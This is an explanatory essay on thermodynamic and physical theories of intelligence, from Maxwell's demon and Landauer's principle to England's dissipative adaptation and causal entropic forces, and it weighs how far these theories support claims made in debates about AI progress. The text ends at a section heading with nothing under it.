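# Thermodynamic and Physical Accounts of Intelligence in Debates about AI Progress

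## The physics behind the arguments, and four kinds of claim

Thermodynamic and physical accounts of intelligence are attempts to explain, measure or set limits on intelligence in terms of energy, heat and entropy. They go back to an 1867 thought experiment in which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell asked whether a clever enough being could violate the second law of thermodynamics. They became more exact from the 1960s on, when physicists worked out how much energy it takes to process information. In the 2020s the same ideas entered public arguments about how far artificial intelligence (AI) can go and whether anyone should try to slow it down.

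People who appeal to physics in these arguments make four kinds of claim, and they often shift from one to another. A constraint claim is that physics limits what a thinking machine can do. Rolf Landauer made one in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), where he argued that a computer must give off some heat each time it erases a bit. The pseudonymous Beff Jezos made a tendency claim in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a text of effective accelerationism (e/acc, a movement begun in 2022 that wants technology and AI to advance as fast as possible). He wrote that matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, and that life emerged that way. An identity claim treats intelligence itself as a physical quantity, such as the number of bits a system learns per joule of energy it uses. An ought claim draws advice from physics. Jezos makes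 one of these too when he writes that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" (quoted in the essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*).

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. Landauer's minimum would hold in a universe without life, so a laboratory test of it doesn't show that matter drifts towards intelligence. Even if matter does drift that way, it doesn't follow that anyone should help it along, since people sometimes have good reason to resist natural tendencies, as when they build railings to prevent falls. Whether or not it is useful to define intelligence in bits per joule, the definition doesn't show that anything in nature increases that number.

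### Entropy, work and heat

The molecules in a box of gas can be arranged in an enormous number of ways that look the same from outside. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer knows of the system's overall state, such as its volume and temperature. If there are Ω such arrangements, all equally likely, the entropy is S = k_B ln Ω, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If some arrangements are more likely than others, the formula becomes S = −k_B Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is the probability of arrangement i. Under Rudolf Clausius's older definition, which does not involve molecules, heat Q flowing into a body at temperature T raises the body's entropy by Q/T.

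The second law of thermodynamics is that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, except by rare fluctuation. For example, if a box holds 100 molecules, each as likely to be on the left as on the right, the chance of finding all of them on the left at a given moment is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10³⁰. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so the same fluctuation there is far less likely.

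Energy enters or leaves a system as work or as heat. Work is energy in an orderly form that can lift a weight. Heat is energy that passes between bodies at different temperatures through the random motion of their molecules. Work turns into heat easily, as when people rub their hands together, and physicists call the change dissipation when it is irreversible. The second law restricts the opposite change. In Lord Kelvin's version, no process can turn heat from a source at a single temperature into work without causing some other change.

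A system's free energy, F = U − TS, is the part of its energy that can do work at a given temperature T, where U is its total internal energy and S is its entropy. At constant temperature, the work a system does cannot exceed the drop in F. This free energy differs from the variational free energy in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory, which is a statistical bound on how surprising an observation is under a model.

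The second law allows entropy to fall in one place if it rises at least as much elsewhere. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) writes the law as ΔS + Q/T ≥ 0, where ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy and Q is the heat it gives to surroundings at temperature T. The system can therefore become more orderly if it gives off enough heat. Suppose a refrigerator at 275 K, in a kitchen at 295 K, draws 1,000 joules of heat out of the food. The entropy inside falls by 1,000/275, or about 3.64 joules per kelvin. If the compressor uses 300 joules of electrical work, the kitchen receives 1,300 joules of heat and its entropy rises by 1,300/295, or about 4.41 joules per kelvin. Total entropy rises by about 0.77 joules per kelvin. Any refrigerator would need at least about 73 joules of work to do this, because with less, total entropy would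 fall.

An organism is in the same position. It takes in free energy as food or sunlight and gives off heat and waste. The entropy it sends out at least makes up for the order it builds, so life obeys the second law, although people sometimes say otherwise. The law permits such order but does not require refrigerators or organisms to exist.

### Order that lasts while energy flows

A candle flame keeps its shape for hours although the molecules in it change from moment to moment. The chemist Ilya Prigogine, who won the Nobel Prize in 1977, coined the term "dissipative structure" for an ordered pattern that lasts only while energy flows through it. The usual laboratory example is a thin layer of liquid over a burner. Under gentle heating, heat passes up through the liquid without making it circulate. Past a threshold, the liquid starts to circulate in a regular pattern of cells, which disappears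 when the heating stops. While the pattern lasts, its entropy stays constant because the liquid passes all the entropy it produces on to its surroundings.

Hurricanes and living things also fit the description, which is why the concept attracts people who want a physics of intelligence. The concept alone doesn't imply that such systems develop in any particular direction. Prigogine's theorem that systems settle into the steady state with the lowest rate of entropy production holds only close to equilibrium, and attempts to extend it to strongly driven systems failed.

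### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

The link between information and thermodynamics goes back to Maxwell's 1867 letter to his fellow physicist Peter Guthrie Tait. In it, Maxwell imagines two vessels, A and B, containing gas at the same temperature and separated by a wall with a small hole. A tiny being watches the molecules and works a weightless slide over the hole, letting slow molecules pass from A to B and fast ones from B to A. After a while A is hot and B is cold, though nobody has done any work, and the temperature difference could be used to run an engine. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, reprints the letter, including Maxwell's verdict on whether people could do the same: "Only we can't, not being clever enough." Kelvin later called the being a "demon".

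Marian Smoluchowski showed that a microscopic trapdoor could not replace the demon, because heat would make the trapdoor jiggle and let molecules through in both directions. If the demon can succeed, it is because it has information about the molecules.

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a box containing one molecule, in contact with surroundings at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, sees which half holds the molecule, and records left or right in a memory. It then attaches a weight to the partition so that the weight rises as the molecule pushes the partition toward the empty side. The molecule bounces against the partition and drives it slowly to the end of the box, while heat from the surroundings replaces the energy the molecule loses. The demon then removes the partition, and the gas is back in its original state.

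A gas of one molecule has pressure k_B T/V, so summing pressure times change in volume as it expands from V/2 to V gives work of k_B T ln 2. Each cycle seems to turn that much heat from a single source entirely into work, which Kelvin's statement forbids. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues describe an experiment that did extract k_B T ln 2 of work per bit of information, with a fidelity of 75 per cent, using an electron on two metal islands in place of the molecule. They also give the general rule that a measurement raises a system's free energy by k_B T times the mutual information, a measure of how much one can learn about the system from the record. For one error-free answer to "left or right?", the mutual information is ln 2.

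Szilard assumed that measurement must produce the missing entropy, and Léon Brillouin later attributed it to the light that the demon needs in order to see. Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, and Oliver Penrose independently gave the explanation that became conventional. At the end of the cycle the gas is back in its initial state, but the memory still holds "left" or "right". The demon has to reset the memory before it can repeat the cycle, and the reset takes at least k_B T ln 2 of work, which is all the work that the engine produced.

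The philosophers John Earman and John Norton object that the argument is unnecessary if the demon obeys the second law, because there is nothing left to explain, and insufficient if it doesn't, because no rule about information will stop it. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, concedes that they have a point but defends the argument as an explanation of which step produces the offsetting entropy. Kastner agrees that the demon fails, but uses Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to place that entropy back at the measurement. Kastner also disputes Hemmo and Shenker's view that a demon is compatible with fundamental physics. If they were right, it would matter a great deal here, because intelligence could beat the second law.

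### Landauer's principle and its test

Landauer came to the reset from engineering. He pictured a bit as a particle in a landscape with two valleys, ZERO and ONE, and a hill between them, and asked what it takes to put the particle in ONE wherever it starts. An operator who knows the particle is in ZERO can push it over the hill, slow it down on the far side and recover the energy. But a computer applies the same push to every bit without checking its state first. Without friction, no single push can work for both starting points, because in reverse a particle at rest in ONE would have to end up in two different places, which deterministic mechanics doesn't allow. With friction, a single push can easily work for both, but friction produces heat.

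Landauer calculated the heat by counting states. The bit could be in either valley before the reset but only one afterwards, so its entropy drops by k_B ln 2. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which at temperature T means heat of at least k_B T ln 2 on average. At 300 K, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at this limit. The Landauer limit doesn't depend on the speed of the operation or what the memory is made of. Landauer added that his reasoning did not guarantee that any device could reach the limit, and real chips still give off far more heat.

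Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon tested the principle in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account. They used a silica bead two micrometres across, suspended in water, as a one-bit memory. A laser beam switched between two spots about a micrometre apart, fast enough to create two valleys in the bead's potential energy, with a hill between them. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser, which lowered the hill from more than 8 k_B T to about 2.2 k_B T. They then moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead towards "0" with steadily growing force, stopped the push and raised the hill again. Equal numbers of runs began in each valley, and the procedure was the same for both. The team repeated each setting a few hundred times and calculated the heat from the bead's path.

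Slower erasures gave off less heat on average. The fitted curve falls with one over the duration of the push and levels off at 0.72 k_B T, compared with the theoretical limit of 0.693 k_B T. The individual points have error bars of 0.15 k_B T. The limit applies only to the average. Some single runs gave off less heat than the limit, and a few even absorbed heat, because a chance kick from the water caused the erasure.

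The test has limitations. The bead ended up in the wrong valley in roughly one run in twenty, and the averages exclude those runs. The team measured only the heat from the drag and used simulation to estimate the rest at about a tenth of the limit. They report that two independent experiments later confirmed the result. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) classifies the Lyon experiment as a test under partial erasure and describes a different set-up in which a feedback system creates the two valleys.

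*Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) raises the more basic objection that experiments of this type count the heat the particle gives off but omit the work of reshaping the landscape around it. This seems to describe accurately what the Lyon group measured. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a complete memory device could run at k_B T ln 2 per bit. The objection doesn't threaten the limit itself, since counting the extra work can only raise the total.

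### Computing without erasure

The limit applies to logically irreversible operations, in which the output does not determine the input. An AND gate is irreversible because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0. Landauer thought that useful computers could not avoid such operations. He argued that a machine that kept enough information to run every step backwards would fill up with intermediate results, and that supplying it with blank memory would only move the erasing to another part of the job.

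Bennett found a way round this in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973). His machine keeps a history of every step. When it reaches the answer, it copies the answer onto a blank tape and then runs backwards, using the history to undo each step until the history is blank again. Only the input and the answer remain. The history can be erased reversibly because it follows from the input, whereas truly random data would need irreversible erasure. Copying onto a blank tape doesn't have to dissipate a minimum amount of energy either, because it can also be reversed. Bennett holds that any deterministic computation can run this way if it keeps a copy of its input, and that it need not take much more time or memory than the original.

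In principle, then, computation requires no minimum energy per step. Some laboratory evidence supports this. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites an experiment in which charge crossed a resistor without any loss of information and dissipated much less than k_B T ln 2. Bennett adds a natural example, the copying of DNA into RNA, which appears to be nearly reversible. Using the Landauer limit as a cap on intelligence requires showing that intelligence needs a certain amount of erasure, which is much harder than stating the limit. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, Landauer (1994) reviewed the search for the physical limits of information handling and concluded that most of the initially plausible conjectures had turned out wrong, including some of his own.

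### What can happen and how fast

In most of the machines Bennett considers, the heat released per step goes to zero only as the speed does. The exception is a frictionless computer made of colliding balls, which needs perfect isolation from heat and noise. Classical thermodynamics leaves out time and treats changes as if they took place infinitely slowly. It covers which changes can happen, and kinetics covers how fast they do.

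A newspaper in air would lose a great deal of free energy by burning, but it can lie in an attic for a century because an energy barrier keeps it from igniting. The rate at which a system crosses such a barrier by chance falls exponentially with the barrier's height divided by k_B T. The Lyon bead, for example, hopped between valleys about once in 3,000 seconds when the barrier was 8 k_B T high, and about once in 10 seconds when it was 2.2 k_B T high. That is a factor of 300, close to the 330 that the exponential alone would give. The two valleys were equally deep in both cases, so thermodynamics favoured neither, and only the kinetics had changed. Therefore, even if a free-energy argument that matter or civilisation is heading for some state is sound, it cannot be used to work out when that state will be reached.

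Faster erasure also gives off more heat. On the fitted curve from Lyon, an erasure with a 40-second push gives off about 0.9 k_B T and one with a 5-second push about 2.3 k_B T. Landauer found the same tradeoff in his 1961 model, where a deeper target valley makes a bit switch sooner, but the energy from the particle's extra drop becomes heat.

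## Does energy flow drive matter towards life and intelligence?

The second law permits organisms but doesn't require them. A tendency claim therefore needs a reason why matter with energy flowing through it should become lifelike more often than it stays simple. Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the best-known attempt to find one. Matter is "driven" when something outside it, such as sunlight or an oscillating field, keeps doing work on it. England proposed that driven matter tends to reach arrangements whose formation absorbed and dissipated a lot of work, which he called dissipative adaptation. He had started from a different problem, the least heat a living thing must give off to copy itself. His answer to that problem is a constraint claim, though people sometimes treat it as support for the tendency claim.

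### The cost of making a copy

England's work rests on a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine filming the molecules of a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T and then playing the film backwards. Newton's laws allow both versions. If P is the probability that the molecules follow a given path from a given starting point, the Crooks relation is

P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(Q / k_B T),

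where Q is the heat that the forward version releases into the surroundings. A path that releases no heat is equally likely in either direction. One that releases 10 k_B T is about 22,000 times likelier forwards than backwards.

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended this from exact molecular paths to conditions that an observer could recognise, such as "one healthy bacterium" (I) and "two healthy bacteria" (II). Many microscopic arrangements fit each description. By averaging over all the paths between them, he obtained

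⟨Q⟩ / k_B T + ΔS_int ≥ ln [π(I → II) / π(II → I)].

Here ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat released, ΔS_int is the change in the system's own entropy in units of k_B, and each π is the probability of going from one condition to the other in a set time. The left side is the total entropy produced. The ordinary second law requires only that this total not be negative, while England's version sets a higher minimum for processes that are hard to reverse. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived the relation using deterministic dynamics instead of England's random dynamics, and added a similar one that also holds for quantum systems. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), some people consider the extension unnecessary because the usual accounting for open systems already covers entropy produced inside a system and entropy flowing across its boundary.

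England then applied the inequality to a population in which each member copies itself at a rate g and turns back into its ingredients at a rate δ. It becomes

Δq / k_B T + Δs_int ≥ ln (g / δ),

where Δq is the heat released in making one copy and Δs_int is the accompanying change in internal entropy. Δs_int is negative if the copy and any by-products are more orderly than the ingredients, and this raises the heat required. A low δ means that copies last a long time. In a growing population g is larger than δ, so the right side is positive and copying must produce entropy.

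For two replicators with the same δ and Δs_int, the one that releases more heat has a higher maximum growth rate, which sounds like a tendency towards dissipation. But a replicator can also raise its maximum by being simpler or by falling apart sooner, so the formula, taken at face value, gives fragile molecules an advantage over durable ones. England's example is an RNA molecule that doubles in about an hour and whose bonds last about four years in water. He estimated that the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and it releases roughly 10. The same reaction with DNA, whose bonds last some 30 million years, would have to release at least 16, so it could not run at that speed.

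His estimate for the gut bacterium *E. coli* attracted more attention. The backward probability, the chance that a new cell turns back into food, is hard to estimate because nobody has ever seen this happen. England argued that it must be lower than the chance that every peptide bond holding the cell's proteins together breaks spontaneously. He assumed 1.6 billion such bonds, a half-life of about 600 years for each, and 20 minutes per division. From this he calculated that the cell must release at least about 42 k_B T of heat per bond, with the entropy of assembling the ingredients adding at most 10. A real cell growing at full speed releases 220, less than six times the minimum. England called this relatively close to the maximum efficiency in MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow*.

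The ratio is sensitive to the assumptions. A preprint of the same work, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), put it below three. England later lowered the minimum from 75 to 42 k_B T per bond by allowing for the new bonds that the cell keeps making. He also accepted that this limit might allow the bacterium to grow dramatically faster while producing the same heat, because the speeds of particular reactions probably constrain its growth much more than thermodynamics does.

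Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality but rejects the usual reading of the version with g and δ. A replicator catalyses its own formation, and a catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions. Suppose a molecule X turns an ingredient A into another X. The reverse reaction needs two X molecules to meet, so its rate rises with the square of their number, whereas England's formula requires a fixed rate per molecule. X turning back into A unaided would have a fixed rate per molecule, but if X mainly disappeared this way, it would also mainly form from A unaided, and so would not be a replicator. Kolchinsky confirms the conflict by extending the bound to a population of n. The minimum entropy produced per copy then includes an extra ln n, which grows without limit, although the entropy actually produced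 per copy is finite.

In practice most replicators decay into waste, through a separate reaction with its own energetics. England used such reactions to estimate δ and assumed that replicators turn back into their ingredients even more slowly. Kolchinsky points out that this assumption can be wrong. When pyrophosphate, a by-product of RNA copying, is plentiful, the copying reaction can run backwards as fast as one unit of the chain per minute, compared with about four years for breakdown by water. The assumption probably holds for *E. coli*, but the resulting minimum is too low to be useful. The cells die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, and using that value for δ gives a minimum of 7.6 k_B T per copy, less than the roughly 20 k_B T released by a single molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel. England's figures imply that the actual value is about 3.3 × 10¹¹ k_B T.

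Even a tight minimum would not explain why copying starts, because the inequality compares how likely a process is with how likely its reverse is. A log is far more likely to burn than to form out of smoke and ash, but we can't infer from this whether a given log will burn, rot or lie there for years.

### Comparing two possible futures

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, a paper that the e/acc notes cite, made the comparison that the bound on copying leaves out. Suppose a driven system starts in condition I and could be in either II or III some time later. The Crooks relation applies to both routes, so dividing one version by the other gives the relative probability of the outcomes. After some approximations,

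ln [P(II) / P(III)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [R(II) / R(III)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

where each Δ stands for the value for II minus the value for III.

Ω again counts microscopic arrangements, and an outcome with a larger Ω is more likely. R is the probability of returning to I in the same time if the drive also runs in reverse. An outcome with a larger R is also more likely, because a low energy barrier makes the outcome easier both to leave and to reach, so R measures how accessible it is.

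Ψ is the average heat released on the way to an outcome, divided by k_B T. Because energy is conserved, this heat equals the work the system absorbed from the drive minus any rise in its own energy. Ψ is therefore high for outcomes with low energy, as in ordinary thermodynamics, and also for outcomes that formed by absorbing a lot of work. Φ corrects for variation in the heat from one path to another, so a route that reliably releases heat is favored over one with the same average but large swings.

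Dissipative adaptation comes from the last two terms. Among outcomes with the same Ω and the same R, the most likely are those with the highest Ψ − Φ. A weight on a spring absorbs the most energy when pushed at its natural frequency, and a collection of particles likewise absorbs more in some arrangements than in others. Perunov and colleagues conclude that driven matter should tend to pass through arrangements that resonate with the drive. It would then look adapted to its surroundings without reproduction or natural selection.

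They illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three valleys in a row, separated by two hills of equal height ΔE. An outside drive moves the left valley and the left hill up and down together, so the climb out of the left valley is always ΔE. When the left hill is at its lowest, the particle is exp(ΔE / 2k_B T) times more likely to hop left than right. A hop to the left then releases ΔE/2 of heat, while a hop to the right releases none. If ΔE is 10 k_B T, the ratio is about 150 at that moment and about 27 on average over a cycle.

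The model gives this result because Perunov and colleagues made the return journeys equally hard. Without that condition, dissipation can make no difference. If there is no drive and the left valley is 10 k_B T deeper than the right one, with the hills still equal, a hop to the left releases 10 k_B T more heat. Yet the first hop is equally likely to go either way, because the particle only has to get over a hill. In the formula, the extra Ψ exactly cancels the lower R, since the climb out of the deeper valley is e¹⁰ times less likely. If the left hill were also higher, the particle would usually go right first, to the outcome that dissipates less.

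So high dissipation decides the outcome only if the other factors are equal or nearly so, and for anything complicated nobody knows whether they are. Calculating R requires the rates of all the system's possible transitions, and Perunov and colleagues admit that someone who knew those rates might as well simulate the system and "just see what happens". Much of the heat in a driven system can also come from futile cycles that return it to its starting state. These cycles raise Ψ and Φ together without affecting where the system goes.

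Rare paths cause a further problem. Before any approximation, the formula contains averages of exp(−Q / k_B T), and paths that release little heat dominate these averages even when they almost never occur. For example, if one path in a million releases no heat and the rest each release 20 k_B T, that one path contributes nearly 500 times as much to the average as all the others combined. Perunov and colleagues deal with this by averaging only over the likely paths, but R then becomes the probability of retracing those particular paths in reverse, which is no easier to determine.

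England discussed these limits in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015). He acknowledged that he had said little about the rare paths, but he thought the problem could be dealt with. He also said that matter may lose the ability to absorb more work after absorbing a lot of it. For example, a sound at the right pitch can make a goblet ring, but it can also shatter it. Dissipation therefore need not increase over time. His account agrees with Prigogine's theorem close to equilibrium.

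### Simulations and a robot swarm

England and his colleagues looked for the effect in two simulations, both published in 2017. In *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*, Horowitz and England simulated mixtures of chemicals with randomly chosen reactions between them. The environment drove the reactions strongly only at rare combinations of concentrations, but over time the mixtures tended towards states in which the driving was extreme. In *Self-organized resonance during search of a diverse chemical space*, Kachman, Owen and England simulated particles that formed and broke bonds while a periodic force pushed them. Structures that resonated with the force appeared, and the extra work they absorbed helped them persist.

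The two simulations are good evidence that the mechanism can operate but weak evidence about how often it does, because each had a strong energy source that a few special arrangements could tap. Nothing in either simulation copied itself or stored a description of its surroundings.

*Low rattling* (Chvykov et al., 2021) tested a related idea on physical machines. A few small robots with flapping arms were placed inside a ring, where they could move only by pushing against each other and the wall. "Rattling" measures how erratically the drive, here the flapping, moves the system out of a given arrangement. The prediction is that the probability of finding the system in an arrangement falls exponentially with that arrangement's rattling. Sand on a vibrating plate behaves similarly, since grains bounce around where the plate shakes and collect along the lines where it stays still. The robots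 settled into a few repeating patterns of movement when their arms flapped regularly, but this order disappeared when the flapping became more random.

The robot experiment is the best laboratory support for a general principle of order in driven matter, but it doesn't support the idea that such matter tends towards high dissipation. The probability of an arrangement depends on how predictably the system responds to the drive when it is in that arrangement. The response can be predictable whether the system takes in a lot of energy or a little, as when sand gathers where it takes in the least.

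### When more dissipation makes things worse

Living things have to dissipate energy, but dissipating more does not always make them work better. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, tested models of three biological processes and found cases in each where more dissipation did not improve performance.

Kinesin is a molecular motor that hauls cargo along fibres inside cells, using ATP as fuel. Using a published model of kinesin with rates fitted to experiments, Baiesi and Maes put the motor under a heavy load and raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimoles per litre. Dissipation rose throughout, but the motor's efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that goes into pulling the load, peaked at about 3.5 millimoles per litre and then fell. In a model of a biological clock based on the Brusselator, an oscillating chemical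 reaction that Prigogine helped to devise, ticking was also most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation.

Their remaining case, and the closest of the three to intelligence, is sensory adaptation, in which a cell returns its internal activity to a preferred level after an outside signal changes. Earlier research had reported a general link between dissipation and accuracy, but when Baiesi and Maes varied the noise in the feedback, the error was smallest at an intermediate rate of dissipation. Varying the speed of the feedback also showed no general correlation between dissipation and accuracy.

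They trace these results to the mathematical form of the jump rates. The rate of any jump between two states can be written as ψ exp(s/2), where s is the entropy (in units of k_B) that the jump adds to the surroundings. The reverse jump has the same ψ but −s in place of s. Entropy production at a jump therefore determines only how much more likely the jump is than its reverse. How often the system uses that route depends on ψ, which reflects barriers and other kinetic details. In models of another motor, myosin V, changing ψ on one route can make the motor walk in the opposite direction.

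Baiesi and Maes also describe a walker that takes random steps left and right among obstacles while a force of strength E pushes it to the right. If a stronger force jams the walker against the obstacles, its average speed can vary as (1 − e^−E)/E and its dissipation as 1 − e^−E. Raising E from 1 to 10 then increases the dissipation by more than half and cuts the speed by a factor of six.

Baiesi and Maes don't claim that more dissipation usually fails to improve performance, and three models couldn't show that. They accept that life needs to be far from equilibrium and that stronger dissipation may well make more complex patterns possible. They also describe their conclusion as not very surprising, since adding a wasteful process to a cell can make it work less well. But their conclusion does rule out using the rate of dissipation as a general score for how well a living system performs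 its functions, including sensing.

### Maximum power, maximum entropy production and the constructal law

Others have proposed broader principles than England's. In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), Alfred Lotka argued that as long as some usable energy goes to waste, organisms that capture more of it will tend to leave more descendants. Natural selection should therefore increase the total flow of energy through living things as far as circumstances allow. In *Time's Speed Regulator* (1955), the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton developed this into the maximum power principle, proposing that successful systems give up efficiency to deliver useful energy faster.

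A battery shows the tradeoff between power and efficiency. If its voltage is V, its internal resistance is r and the device it powers has resistance R, the device receives power V²R / (R + r)². When R is much larger than r, almost all the energy reaches the device, but the power is low. The power is highest when R equals r, and then half the energy heats the battery. Heat engines have the same tradeoff. In *Efficiency of a Carnot engine at maximum power output* (1975), Curzon and Ahlborn calculated that an engine running between absolute temperatures T_h and T_c at maximum power has an efficiency of 1 − √(T_c/T_h). For a British coal-fired power station working between 565 °C and 25 °C, this comes to 40 per cent, compared with the second law's limit of 64 per cent and the plant's actual efficiency of 36 per cent.

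That is a success for reasoning about maximum power, but engineers built the station to produce a lot of electricity. In nature, Lotka's argument applies only to organisms that already reproduce and compete, so it can't explain how life began. It also assumes that energy is the resource they lack. In a desert, a plant that uses sunlight faster but loses more water may well do worse. Even where the principle holds, it doesn't favor intelligence in particular, since plants, algae and bacteria capture nearly all the energy that life on Earth runs on.

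The principle of maximum entropy production applies to non-living systems too. It predicts that a system with several possible steady states will settle into the one that produces entropy fastest. Its best results concern climate. When a heat flow F passes from the tropics at temperature T_h to the poles at T_c, it produces entropy at the rate F(1/T_c − 1/T_h). This rate is zero when there is no flow and when the flow is strong enough to make the two temperatures equal, so the maximum lies in between. In 1975 Garth Paltridge used a maximum of this kind to reproduce approximately how temperature, cloud and heat transport vary with latitude on Earth. Ralph Lorenz and colleagues later applied the idea to Mars and to Saturn's moon Titan.

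This agreement is hard to interpret because the simple calculation leaves out the density of the air and the planet's rate of rotation, both of which affect how an atmosphere carries heat. In 2003 Roderick Dewar tried to derive the principle from statistical mechanics. He treated the possible histories of a system much as Boltzmann treated the arrangements of a gas, and looked for the least biased probabilities that fit the known constraints. Grinstein and Linsker (2007), in *Comments on a derivation and application of the 'maximum entropy production' principle*, found an error that invalidates the derivation for systems far from equilibrium, where flows are no longer proportional to the forces behind them. Dewar later presented the principle as a method of inference, in which a wrong prediction means that the modeller has left out a relevant constraint. This may be a useful way to build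 models, but the principle then no longer describes a tendency in nature that an observation could refute.

Baiesi and Maes hold that maximum entropy production, like Prigogine's theorem, is generally valid only close to equilibrium, which excludes most of what interests biologists. Perunov and colleagues also distance their result from such principles. In their formula, a route with high average dissipation can still be unlikely if the dissipation varies widely.

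The engineer Adrian Bejan put forward the constructal law in the 1990s. It holds that a finite system with something flowing through it can persist only if its shape changes over time to give the flow easier access. The law predicts branching channels like those in river basins, lungs and well-designed cooling systems. It works best in engineering, where a designer decides what has to flow and which quantities stay fixed.

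The constructal law is much less definite as a law of nature, because "easier access" has no single measure. Easier access also doesn't imply more dissipation. Suppose the resistance R of a channel falls. If the current I is fixed, as when a pump delivers a set amount, dissipation is I²R and goes down. If the driving voltage V is fixed, dissipation is V²/R and goes up. Anyone who cites the law as evidence that natural systems tend to dissipate more energy has to show that the fixed-voltage case applies.

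### A flame and a bacterium

Dissipation is not a measure of intelligence, or even of life, because a candle dissipates far more energy per second than a bacterium. England's figures for *E. coli* imply about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² watts per cell. A candle that burns a tenth of a gram of wax a minute gives off about 70 watts, more than 50 trillion times as much. The candle flame also dissipates more per gram. The bacterium dissipates about 4 watts per gram of dry mass, while the hot gas in the flame weighs less than a milligram, so the flame dissipates more than 10,000 times as much for its mass.

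A flame also resembles a living thing in some ways. It keeps its shape, takes in fuel and oxygen, and can light another wick. But the new flame inherits no particular traits from the old one. A candle lit from a blue gas burner burns yellow, because its colour depends on the wax and the air supply. A bacterium passes on its DNA, including any mutations, so natural selection can accumulate small improvements over billions of generations. The bacterium also senses its surroundings and responds to them. As England notes, *E. coli* can spend several hours switching genes on and off to suit the available food before it begins to divide rapidly. Most of that time would count as wasted in a score based on heat.

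A better argument for connecting life with dissipation is that living things can release free energy that would otherwise stay stored. Sugar dissolved in cool water breaks down very slowly on its own, but bacteria can break it down quickly with enzymes. This may be what attracts people to the claim that energy flow drives matter towards life and intelligence. But the argument only explains what living things do to a store of free energy once they exist. It doesn't show that they are likely to arise wherever such a store exists, and it gives no reason to expect them to become more intelligent, since the enzymes work without a brain. The formula in Perunov and colleagues' paper has no term for what a system knows or can do. If two outcomes have equal values of Ω, R, Ψ and Φ, they are equally likely, even if only one of them contains a cell that can find food.

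## Intelligence as keeping options open or avoiding surprise

Two other theories use the mathematics of entropy and free energy but build foresight or belief into the formulas. In 2013 the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour comes from a force that pushes a system towards states with more possible futures. Karl Friston has argued since the mid-2000s that brains, and perhaps all living things, work to keep what they sense unsurprising.

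### A force towards more futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Physicists call this an entropic force and write it as F = T∇S, where ∇S gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, kept the form of this equation but counted paths instead of arrangements. Their force is

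F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ),

where X is the system's present state and S_c is the entropy of all the paths it could follow over the next τ seconds:

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B Σ p(path | X) ln p(path | X).

If 1,000 equally likely paths lead out of one state and only 10 lead out of its neighbour, the force points towards the state with 1,000. The force disappears if τ is zero, if every position is equivalent, or if nothing is random, since then only one path leads out of each state.

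For a rubber band, T is the temperature a thermometer would show, but the "causal path temperature" T_c only sets the strength of the push, and the experimenter chooses it. The simulated systems also have an ordinary heat reservoir at a separate temperature. Wissner-Gross and Freer found interesting behaviour when k_B T_c was larger than the typical energy of the system's own motion and τ was longer than its natural timescale. For a pole on a cart, that energy is what it takes to lift the pole. Raising the centre of mass of a 100-gram pole by half a metre takes about 0.5 joules, so T_c would have to be above 3.5 × 10²² kelvin, more than a quadrillion times the temperature at the centre of the Sun.

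In the simplest demonstration, the force moved a particle to the middle of a box, where it was farthest from the walls. Wissner-Gross and Freer then simulated a pole hanging from a cart and applied the force only to the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. They explain that an upright pole can reach any other angle with little extra energy. A whirling pole also passes through every angle, but it keeps turning the same way, which limits the variety of its motion.

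The tool-use puzzle is based on tests for chimpanzees and crows. A large disk represents the animal. One small disk is within its reach, and another is in a tube too narrow for the large disk to enter. The force acted only on the large disk, which knocked the loose small disk into the tube, where it hit the trapped disk and freed it. Freeing the trapped disk raises the path entropy, S_c, because S_c covers the movements of every disk.

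In the cooperation puzzle, two disks in separate compartments each had a handle. A string joined the handles and ran round a bar that carried a third disk, out of reach. Pulling both ends of the string at once moved the bar much farther than pulling only one end or pulling them at different times. A separate causal entropic force acted on each of the first two disks. These disks lined up, pushed down on the handles together and brought the third disk into their compartments.

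### Where the foresight comes from

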